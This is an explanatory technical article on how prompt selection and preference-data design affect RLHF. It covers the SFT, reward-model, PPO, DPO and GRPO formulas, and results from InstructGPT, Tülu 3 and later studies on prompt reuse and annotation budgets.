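# How the choice of prompts and the design of preference data affect the results of RLHF

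## Where data choices enter RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of web text. With only that training, it continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. RLHF is part of post-training, the later phase in which developers turn such a model into an assistant. People, or other language models in their place, compare answers to the same prompt, which is the question or instruction given to the model. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The method suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as a helpful tone or the right amount of detail.

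*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the modern method to 2017 experiments in which people chose between short clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the sequence of stages that most descriptions still follow, and ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. Developers in 2026 run many more rounds of training and add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The leading developers do not publish their full training methods, so much of the public evidence on data choices comes from smaller, open models.

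RLHF requires choosing the prompts for each stage, the answers to compare, the form of the judgement and the judge. How each choice can affect the finished model depends on where the data enters the few training formulas.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team collects prompts, obtains an example answer (a demonstration) for each from a person or another model, and trains the language model to imitate the demonstrations by minimising

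$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to $y$ as an answer to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. Teams normally leave the prompt's words out of this loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

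The next stage is preference collection. For each prompt on a second list, the team samples two answers, typically from the SFT model, and a judge marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Judges can also give rankings or scores. The preference pairs form a dataset, $D_{\text{pref}}$. Each entry $(x, y_w, y_l)$ contains a prompt, the chosen answer ($w$ for "winner") and the rejected answer ($l$ for "loser").

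A separate model, the reward model, converts these pairs into something that a training algorithm can use, namely a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for any answer to any prompt, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

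$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that judges will take the higher-scoring answer 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The team fits the reward model by minimising

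$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the pair adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the pair adds about 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score gap is almost three times as large. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore change it very little, even if the dataset contains many of them.

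The loss never compares answers to different prompts, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does no harm in principle. However, a raw score of, say, 4 can mean different things for different prompts.

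Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training is now called the policy, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\text{RL}}$ is a third list of prompts, without answers or labels, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy writes the answers itself during training. The first term is the average reward score of those answers, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own answers. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen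 copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's inaccuracies, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, PPO draws a batch of RL prompts, samples answers from the current policy, scores them, subtracts the penalty, and adjusts the policy to make answers with better-than-expected totals more likely. Answers sampled from the current policy are called on-policy, and answers from other models or from people are called off-policy.

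The objective has an exact solution, which makes plain how much rests on the scores. The best policy $\pi^*$ reweights the reference model's answers by an exponential of their reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Take two answers that the reference model produces equally often, and suppose that the reward model puts one ahead by 0.1, which amounts to a predicted preference of 52.5%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the default in the PPO runs of Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the best policy gives the first answer about seven times as often as the second, since $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. A real training run need not get that far. Still, the pull is in that direction, and a slight lean in the preference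 data, whether it reflects quality or a habit of the judges, can turn into a large change in behaviour.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal on paper without a reward model or any sampling during training. Their derivation turns the exact solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

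$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remaining expression in place of the reward in the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

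$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

All symbols have the same meaning as before. The quantity $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ serves as the reward, so an answer's reward is higher the more likely the policy makes it relative to the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when this reward ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

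PPO and DPO are equivalent at their optima, but in practice they train on different text. PPO trains on new answers sampled from the current policy, while DPO trains on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, perhaps from quite different models. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the preference pairs were sampled from the reference model. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers to narrow the mismatch between the model and the data.

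### Three sets of prompts, three kinds of influence

The formulas contain three prompt sets, and each affects the final model in a different way. The SFT prompts act through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is both the policy's starting point and the model the KL penalty pulls it back towards. The prompts themselves do not appear in the reward-model loss or the reinforcement learning objective. In the usual set-up, the SFT model also writes the answers that judges compare and supplies the reward model's initial weights, so a weakness in the demonstrations can affect the preference data and the reward model as well as the policy.

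Anyone's preferences enter RLHF only through the preference prompts, because the team fits the reward model only on $D_{\text{pref}}$. The model's scores for other kinds of prompts, or for kinds of answers absent from the pairs, are extrapolations. If the pairs contain no medical questions, the reward model still scores medical answers, and nobody can tell from a score alone that it is a guess.

The RL prompts determine which tasks the policy is trained on. The objective is an average over $D_{\text{RL}}$, so the proportions of different kinds of prompts act as weights. If four in five prompts ask for creative writing, a given gain in reward on those prompts raises the objective four times as much as the same gain on all the others. RL prompts need no labels, so a team can add thousands of new ones at little expense, but the reward model must then score answers to prompts that may be very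 different from those in its training data.

DPO trains the policy on the same prompts that were used to collect the preferences, those in $D_{\text{pref}}$. Every prompt used to train the policy therefore comes with a judgement, but extending training to a new subject requires collecting new judgements on that subject.

### The datasets behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes all three of InstructGPT's prompt sets in unusual detail. OpenAI wanted prompts that read like instructions, but users seldom sent them to the base model, GPT-3, which did not follow instructions well. The labellers, about 40 hired contractors, therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples attached, and tasks modelled on the uses that applicants to OpenAI's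 API had described. OpenAI trained a first model on these prompts, opened it to customers in early 2021, and collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, its web-based testing page. It used those prompts in the later stages.

| Prompt set | Written by labellers | From customers | Total | Median length in tokens | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 283 | a demonstration |
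| Preference | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 64 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| RL | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 62 | nothing |

The table covers the training portions of the datasets; a token is a word or a piece of one. Labellers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, 20% of the preference prompts and none of the RL prompts, so InstructGPT learned to imitate on one population of prompts and went through reinforcement learning on another. The SFT prompts are also much longer, and less varied than their number suggests, because Ouyang and colleagues made several training items from one instruction by attaching different selections of its worked examples. The preference and RL prompts are similar in length, and Ouyang and colleagues report a similar mix of uses in both. In the preference set, 45.6% of the customer prompts asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas.

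The team also removed customer prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than 200 from any one user, and stripped out personal information. It split training and test data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one sampled answer each), or about eight answers per RL prompt. Lambert points out that the paper does not document whether individual prompts were used in more than one stage.

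Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. In a side experiment that bears more directly on the choice of prompts, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the SFT model, which had seen fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because public collections favour tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The experiment changed the example answers as well as the prompts, so it cannot isolate the effect of the prompts. But it suggests that more data does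 not make up for a poor match with what users ask.

### A first estimate of how much each choice matters

InstructGPT shows the results of one set of decisions, while Ivison and colleagues compared several. They started with Tülu 2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model made by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 2. They varied the preference data, the algorithm (DPO or PPO), the reward model and the RL prompts in turn, and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks. These cover factual knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (GSM8k, which contains school mathematics problems, and Big-Bench Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), coding (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), safety (ToxiGen and XSTest) and instruction following (AlpacaEval 1 and 2, and IFEval). The overall score is the mean of the six category averages.

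One study compared preference data by training models with DPO on 14 datasets, one of which appears twice under different scoring. The datasets ranged from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs and included human ratings, votes on web forums and preferences generated by other models. Training on UltraFeedback gave the best results. It contains about 61,000 pairs of answers from many models, rated by GPT-4. The study's later comparisons used the version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness.

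| What changed | Comparison | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data, with DPO | SFT model → worst dataset | 56.8 → 51.5 |
| Preference data, with DPO | SFT model → best dataset | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm, on the best dataset | DPO → PPO | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Reward model, with PPO | 13 → 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| RL prompts, with the larger reward model | UltraFeedback prompts → a mix with more mathematics and code | 62.8 → 62.4 |

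Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and, last, the RL prompts. The best preference data raised instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points each, but no dataset changed factual knowledge much. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. It improved most clearly on coding, safety and reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The larger reward model helped mainly on GSM8k, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The choice of RL prompts did matter when the goal was narrow. Training on questions from GSM8k's training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, brought accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

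The top of this ranking looks fairly solid. The table overstates the gain from preference data because it includes the benefit of doing any preference training at all, but UltraFeedback still beat the next best dataset, Nectar, by 1.8 points, more than the 1.2 points gained by changing the algorithm on UltraFeedback. Some of the measured gain may be circular, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings and AlpacaEval scores models by how often GPT-4 prefers their answers. Ivison and colleagues note this match between training and evaluation.

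The RL prompts' last place in the ranking is much less certain. The 14 preference datasets differed in almost every respect, while the alternative prompt mix replaced only part of a pool that was already diverse and suited to the reward model. The ranking therefore reflects how much the tested options differed as well as how much each ingredient can matter. In a repeat with Llama 3 8B as the base model, PPO with the larger reward model scored 65.8. Switching to the mixed prompts lowered this to 58.9, with reasoning falling from 60.8 to 40.6. That drop is bigger than any change in the table above. It may be an accident of one training run, but it is evidence against the view that RL prompts matter little.

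Ivison and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one family of fine-tuned models on two base models, ran no multilingual tests, and did not account for the fact that PPO needs much more computing. The study's age is another limit, since it dates from 2024 and relies mostly on a model from 2023. Its RL training made a single pass over at most 60,908 prompts. By 2026, as Lambert describes, reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing in post-training, so the prompts for that stage can help or harm the results more. Later sections compare the ranking with newer work, one choice at a time.

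## Reusing the SFT prompts or taking new ones

A team starting post-training usually has one pool of prompts, gathered from users, public datasets and other language models. It collects demonstrations for some of them to use in SFT. For preference collection and reinforcement learning, it can reuse those prompts or use others that the model has never trained on. InstructGPT gives little guidance on this choice, because its later prompts were also of a different type from its SFT prompts.

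Prompts used after SFT can be similar to the SFT prompts in subject and format, or they can be the same prompts. Most of the evidence favours using similar prompts without heavily repeating the same ones, but nearly all of it comes from small models and much of it from mathematics.

### The case for each choice

One reason to reuse the SFT prompts is that the SFT model has already trained on demonstrations for them. It will probably answer on the right subject and in the right format, so the judge compares two reasonable attempts rather than two failures. The reference model should also be a better anchor on these prompts for the KL penalty and the DPO loss. Reuse saves work too, since the team has already collected and filtered the prompts.

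The argument for new prompts is that the model's answers to them are likely to be more varied. SFT raises the probability of one particular answer to each prompt, and after several passes over the data the model may give something close to that answer nearly every time. Suppose 99% of its answers to some prompt follow the demonstration and 1% take a better approach. If the reinforcement learning algorithm samples eight answers, the chance that none takes the better approach is $0.99^8$, or about 92%, and the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. The KL penalty is a smaller obstacle. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the exact solution given earlier makes the two approaches equally common once the better one leads by $0.05 \times \ln 99 \approx 0.23$ in reward, which is a small lead.

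Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that most of the experiments below use, makes the dependence on variety explicit. It samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and, in its standard form, gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, every numerator is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy, apart from the KL penalty.

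A learned reward model would rarely give exact ties, and the result could be worse than no effect. If two nearly identical answers score 2.00 and 2.02, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 3. It would then train on whatever trivial difference caused the gap in scores.

DPO is less exposed to this problem. At the first training step the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios in the loss are zero and every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, whether or not its prompt appeared in SFT. A reused prompt can still produce a poor pair if the SFT model wrote both answers and they barely differ, but this is largely avoided when other models wrote the answers. Based on the formulas, reuse should therefore do more harm in reinforcement learning than in DPO. The results below are consistent with this prediction but do not test it directly.

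### Reused, unused and duplicated prompts in Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed public test for DPO. It documents a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. To make preference pairs, the team sampled answers to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

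Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in SFT with prompts from the same open datasets that they had left out of SFT. Because the sources were the same, the two sets differed mainly in whether the model had trained on them. DPO on the unused prompts produced a better model, though they describe the advantage as slight.

Their final preference data nevertheless combined both kinds:

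| Source of the preference prompts | Pairs | In the 8B mix | In the 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, one answer from the SFT model | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| SFT prompts, both answers from other models | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts that were in SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts left out of SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
| Instructions with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
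| WildChat prompts containing constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Synthetic instructions with constraints | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

WildChat is a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. A constraint is a precise requirement, such as a word limit. The first three rows, which the team labels as reused, account for 49% of the pairs in the 8B mix and 40% in the 70B mix. The true share in the 8B mix is higher, because the synthetic instructions in the last row before the total came from a dataset the team had built for SFT.

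The results with WildChat prompts were the opposite of those in the main test. For the 8B model, adding only WildChat prompts reused from SFT gave a higher average (62.27, the best of the trial mixes) than adding both reused and unused ones (61.55). All the listed trial mixes averaged between 60.54 and 62.27, so these choices had little effect on the average.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that a combination of used and unused prompts works best, but their trials support this only weakly. They started from the SFT prompts and tested the effect of adding other sources, so all but one of the listed mixes contained reused prompts. The list doesn't include a large mix made entirely of new prompts, which would have been the natural comparison. The trials do show that DPO on reused prompts can give good results, at least when most of the answers come from other models.

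The number of distinct prompts mattered more clearly. Performance rose on several benchmarks as the team added preference pairs that each had a different prompt. The team then tested whether adding pairs without new prompts would help as much. UltraFeedback has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, which allows up to six pairs per prompt, and the team used these to build datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. On average, models trained on the largest dataset did about as well as those trained on the smallest, and scores on GSM8k, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fell slightly as prompts were repeated more often.

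A plausible reason is that the extra pairs contain no new judgements, since the judge's scores for the four answers already determine all six comparisons. The larger dataset also includes pairs in which the chosen answer is only the third best of four, and DPO still raises its probability relative to the worst. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether sampling and judging new answers would get more from each prompt.

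In a separate DPO study, reported in *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) never used a prompt in both SFT and preference training, because reusing prompts had given worse results in their early experiments. They mention those results only briefly and give no figures.

### Overlap between SFT and reinforcement learning

The harm from reuse looks much larger in reinforcement learning. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, varied the overlap directly. Autoformalization means translating a mathematical statement from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check, here Lean 4. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for two passes over 20,000 demonstrations, then ran GRPO from that checkpoint on about 16,000 prompts, of which none, 30% or all had appeared in SFT. All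 the prompts came from the same four datasets.

A translation earned no reward if the Lean software rejected it. Otherwise an AI judge, Gemini Flash 3, compared its meaning with a reference translation and scored it from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that passed the software check and scored at least 0.7 with the same judge. The test problems come from Chinese university entrance exams (Gaokao-Formal) and the harder Putnam competition for undergraduates (PutnamBench).

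| Training | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| GRPO only | 28.1 | 11.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO with no reused prompts | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO with 30% reused prompts | 48.6 | 22.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO with all prompts reused | 40.6 | 14.7 |

With full reuse of the SFT prompts, reinforcement learning produced no measurable improvement. Su and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to translate these statements, so its rewards were close to the maximum from the start. Two observations support this explanation. The run with 30% reuse earned the highest average reward in training but did worse in testing than the run with new prompts, and runs with more reuse sampled less varied answers throughout.

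They also suggest that the gain may simply come from covering more problems, in which case memorisation would matter little. With full reuse, the model sees 20,000 distinct prompts over both stages, compared with about 36,000 when all the GRPO prompts are new. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not vary the dataset sizes.

Going from no reuse to 30% lowered the score by only 2.8 points on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other. Each condition had a single training run, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The drop between 30% and 100% is much harder to attribute to chance. This suggests that a team short of prompts can reuse some as long as a substantial share of the RL prompts is new, although Su and colleagues recommend keeping the SFT and RL prompts separate whenever there are enough.

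If the test allows eight attempts at each problem and counts any success, the gap on Gaokao-Formal between SFT alone and SFT followed by GRPO on new prompts shrinks from 10.4 points to 1.8 (70.9% against 72.7%). On those problems, GRPO mostly made the model reliable at translations it could already produce occasionally. On PutnamBench, a gap of 8.8 points remains even with eight attempts.

New prompts need not closely resemble the SFT prompts, either. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies tasks that combine basic reasoning steps and, starting from a single SFT model, varies which combinations appear in reinforcement learning. These were a subset of the SFT combinations, a superset, a partly overlapping set or a completely separate set. The separate set led to the best generalisation, and the four sets ranked the same in longer runs of 1,000 steps. This study changed the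 kind of task, whereas Su and colleagues changed only the individual prompts.

### Matching the demonstrations to the preference answers

A common piece of advice for DPO seems to contradict all this. When the model that wrote the preference data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, which makes every preference prompt an SFT prompt as well.

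SFT on the chosen answers before DPO guards against a weakness of the DPO loss, which depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 5. The gap is then $\beta(-2) - \beta(-5) = 3\beta$. The loss has improved, but the policy is now less likely to give either answer, so the probability must have gone to other answers, which no judge has compared. This risk is greatest when both answers were improbable before training, as they may be when quite different models wrote them. SFT reduces the risk by making the chosen answers more probable before DPO starts.

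Raghavendra and colleagues tested DPO with little or no SFT beforehand. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples in total, using 10%, 1% or none of them for SFT and the rest for DPO. On school mathematics, DPO alone improved the base model little. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT before DPO raised results on tests such as GSM8k by 15–20%. The benefit for instruction following was more gradual.

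To find the cause, the team read 50 of the model's answers to GSM8k questions. The preference data contained step-by-step solutions in a set format, but the base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for steps. DPO alone led to some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the exact format. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the model adopted the format and DPO could work on the content. Lowering $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, also helped a little but could not replace SFT. This small gain fits the idea that a badly matched reference model was holding training back.

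In this experiment the demonstrations and the preference pairs used different prompts, and for mathematics they came from different collections. Rafailov and colleagues wanted SFT to produce a reference model that already writes in the style of the preference data. So this does not require repeating the prompts, and a modest number of demonstrations in the same style can be enough. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers is still a sensible fallback for a team that has only a preference dataset.

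### How SFT data affects later reinforcement learning

Whether reinforcement learning can still improve a model after SFT depends on the answers in the SFT data and how many times the model trains on them, as well as on the prompts. The research on this uses mathematics and logic problems, where a program checks the final answer, so it doesn't directly test learning from human preferences. A reward model also scores style and can be wrong, and either difference could change the results.

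*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO. For Llama 3 8B, the test score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in performance after GRPO, although teams usually use that score to choose which model to train with reinforcement learning. Repeating the SFT data was one reason. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's test score kept rising for up to four passes over the same demonstrations, but its performance after GRPO stopped improving after two. For Qwen3-4B, SFT raised the test score substantially but made performance after GRPO worse.

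Repeating each demonstration once can still help. With the same amount of compute, two passes over half the data usually beat one pass over all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning. The harm comes from heavy repetition. Easy data caused a similar problem. Models trained on only the shortest solutions improved fastest in SFT but ended up behind models trained on a random selection.

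Kang and colleagues found two measurements that help in choosing among SFT models. One is the loss on demonstrations held back from training, which rises when a model has memorised too much. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a Pass@1 of 5% and a Pass@64 of about 96%, since $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$. GRPO can improve the model on such a problem because some of its sampled answers are correct. On Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with final performance was 0.75 for ordinary accuracy after SFT, 0.94 for the held-out loss and 0.95 for Pass@64.

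Pass@64 does not always predict the order of models after reinforcement learning, though. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that differed in how the SFT loss weighted the words of each demonstration. They also found that the order after SFT could reverse after identical reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method that scored best after SFT scored worst at the end. But success over many attempts did not always predict the final order in their comparison. Kang and colleagues varied the data and the number of passes, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied the training objective, which may explain the disagreement.

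Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the source of the demonstrations. A stronger model writes a solution that the model in training would never complete by itself. SFT teaches the opening steps as well as the rest, and in reinforcement learning the policy may then start down a path that it cannot finish. Their remedy, called PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token $y_t$ of a demonstration by

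$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $y_{<j}$ is the text before token $j$, $T$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The product compares how likely the two models are to write the remainder of the solution. If its author gives that remainder a probability of 0.72 and the model in training gives it 0.09, the token counts for about one-eighth of its normal weight. (In practice the method also limits extreme weights.)

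With the same demonstrations and the same GRPO stage, PEAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. The gain was far larger, from 14% to 39%, for a small model that had been trained on another model family's outputs and had the greatest mismatch. Weighting each token only by its own probability ratio, without accounting for the tokens after it, usually did worse than ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR also helped on instruction-following tasks, which are closer to what RLHF is usually used for.

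Their logic experiments used one collection of puzzles for SFT and a different one for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B reached 15.0% with reinforcement learning alone, 53.3% with ordinary SFT first and 61.7% with PEAR. Demonstrations can therefore help greatly even when the later prompts pose different tasks. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that SFT harmed a Qwen3 model in mathematics. Perhaps the base model could already sample correct answers in mathematics but seldom solved the puzzles without help. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise notes that reinforcement learning often needs extensive exploration when there are no demonstrations. It also describes methods that avoid a fixed division of the prompt pool. Some apply SFT where the policy is currently failing and reinforcement learning where it succeeds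 often enough to learn from its own answers.

If SFT's problem is that it fits the model to one answer per prompt, training on several different demonstrations of each prompt should help. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does, although its main experiments compare SFT with reinforcement learning rather than running one after the other. Both methods used the same mathematics prompts. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on general reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per prompt, about 15,000 examples in all, matched GRPO in mathematics but fell short on the general tasks.

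The team then increased the number of demonstrations without adding prompts. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had produced during training, SFT came close to GRPO on the general tasks. When the team added about 98,000 incorrect answers, SFT matched GRPO. Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, more of which appeared in the larger sets. Training on demonstrations from the GRPO-trained version of the model led to better generalisation than training on those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture made up mostly of the former worked best. The team did not test whether SFT on several answers per prompt would also leave a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

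This does not necessarily contradict the Tülu 3 result, in which more pairs per prompt brought no gain. Hou and colleagues sampled new answers, whereas the Tülu 3 team recombined four old ones.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

A team that pays for annotation must decide how many demonstrations to buy as well as which prompts to use. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this question with more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They varied the total budget from 100 to 20,000 examples and used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO.

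Below about 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, performance generally improved as the share of preference data grew, up to around three preference pairs per demonstration, as long as some SFT data remained. The split could matter more than the total, since on three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, however, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

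These comparisons treat a demonstration and a preference pair as equally expensive. In practice a demonstration often costs more, because writing an answer takes longer than choosing between two. Using GPT-4o at early 2025 prices, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference. For human work they cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a wider range from a large project to collect preference data, which paid between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair, with each judgement taking from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. When Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, preference data remained the better purchase after some initial SFT, except when budgets were small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

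At those prices, $1,000 buys roughly 1,000 to 2,000 human demonstrations or about 1,500 human preferences, which is barely beyond the range in which SFT alone did best. The same sum would have bought about 900,000 preferences from GPT-4o. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared the two sources at equal cost in models trained with SFT and DPO, and found that $200–$400 of synthetic preference data was enough to achieve high win rates. Human data needed about a hundred times the budget to match synthetic data on helpfulness, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget tested.

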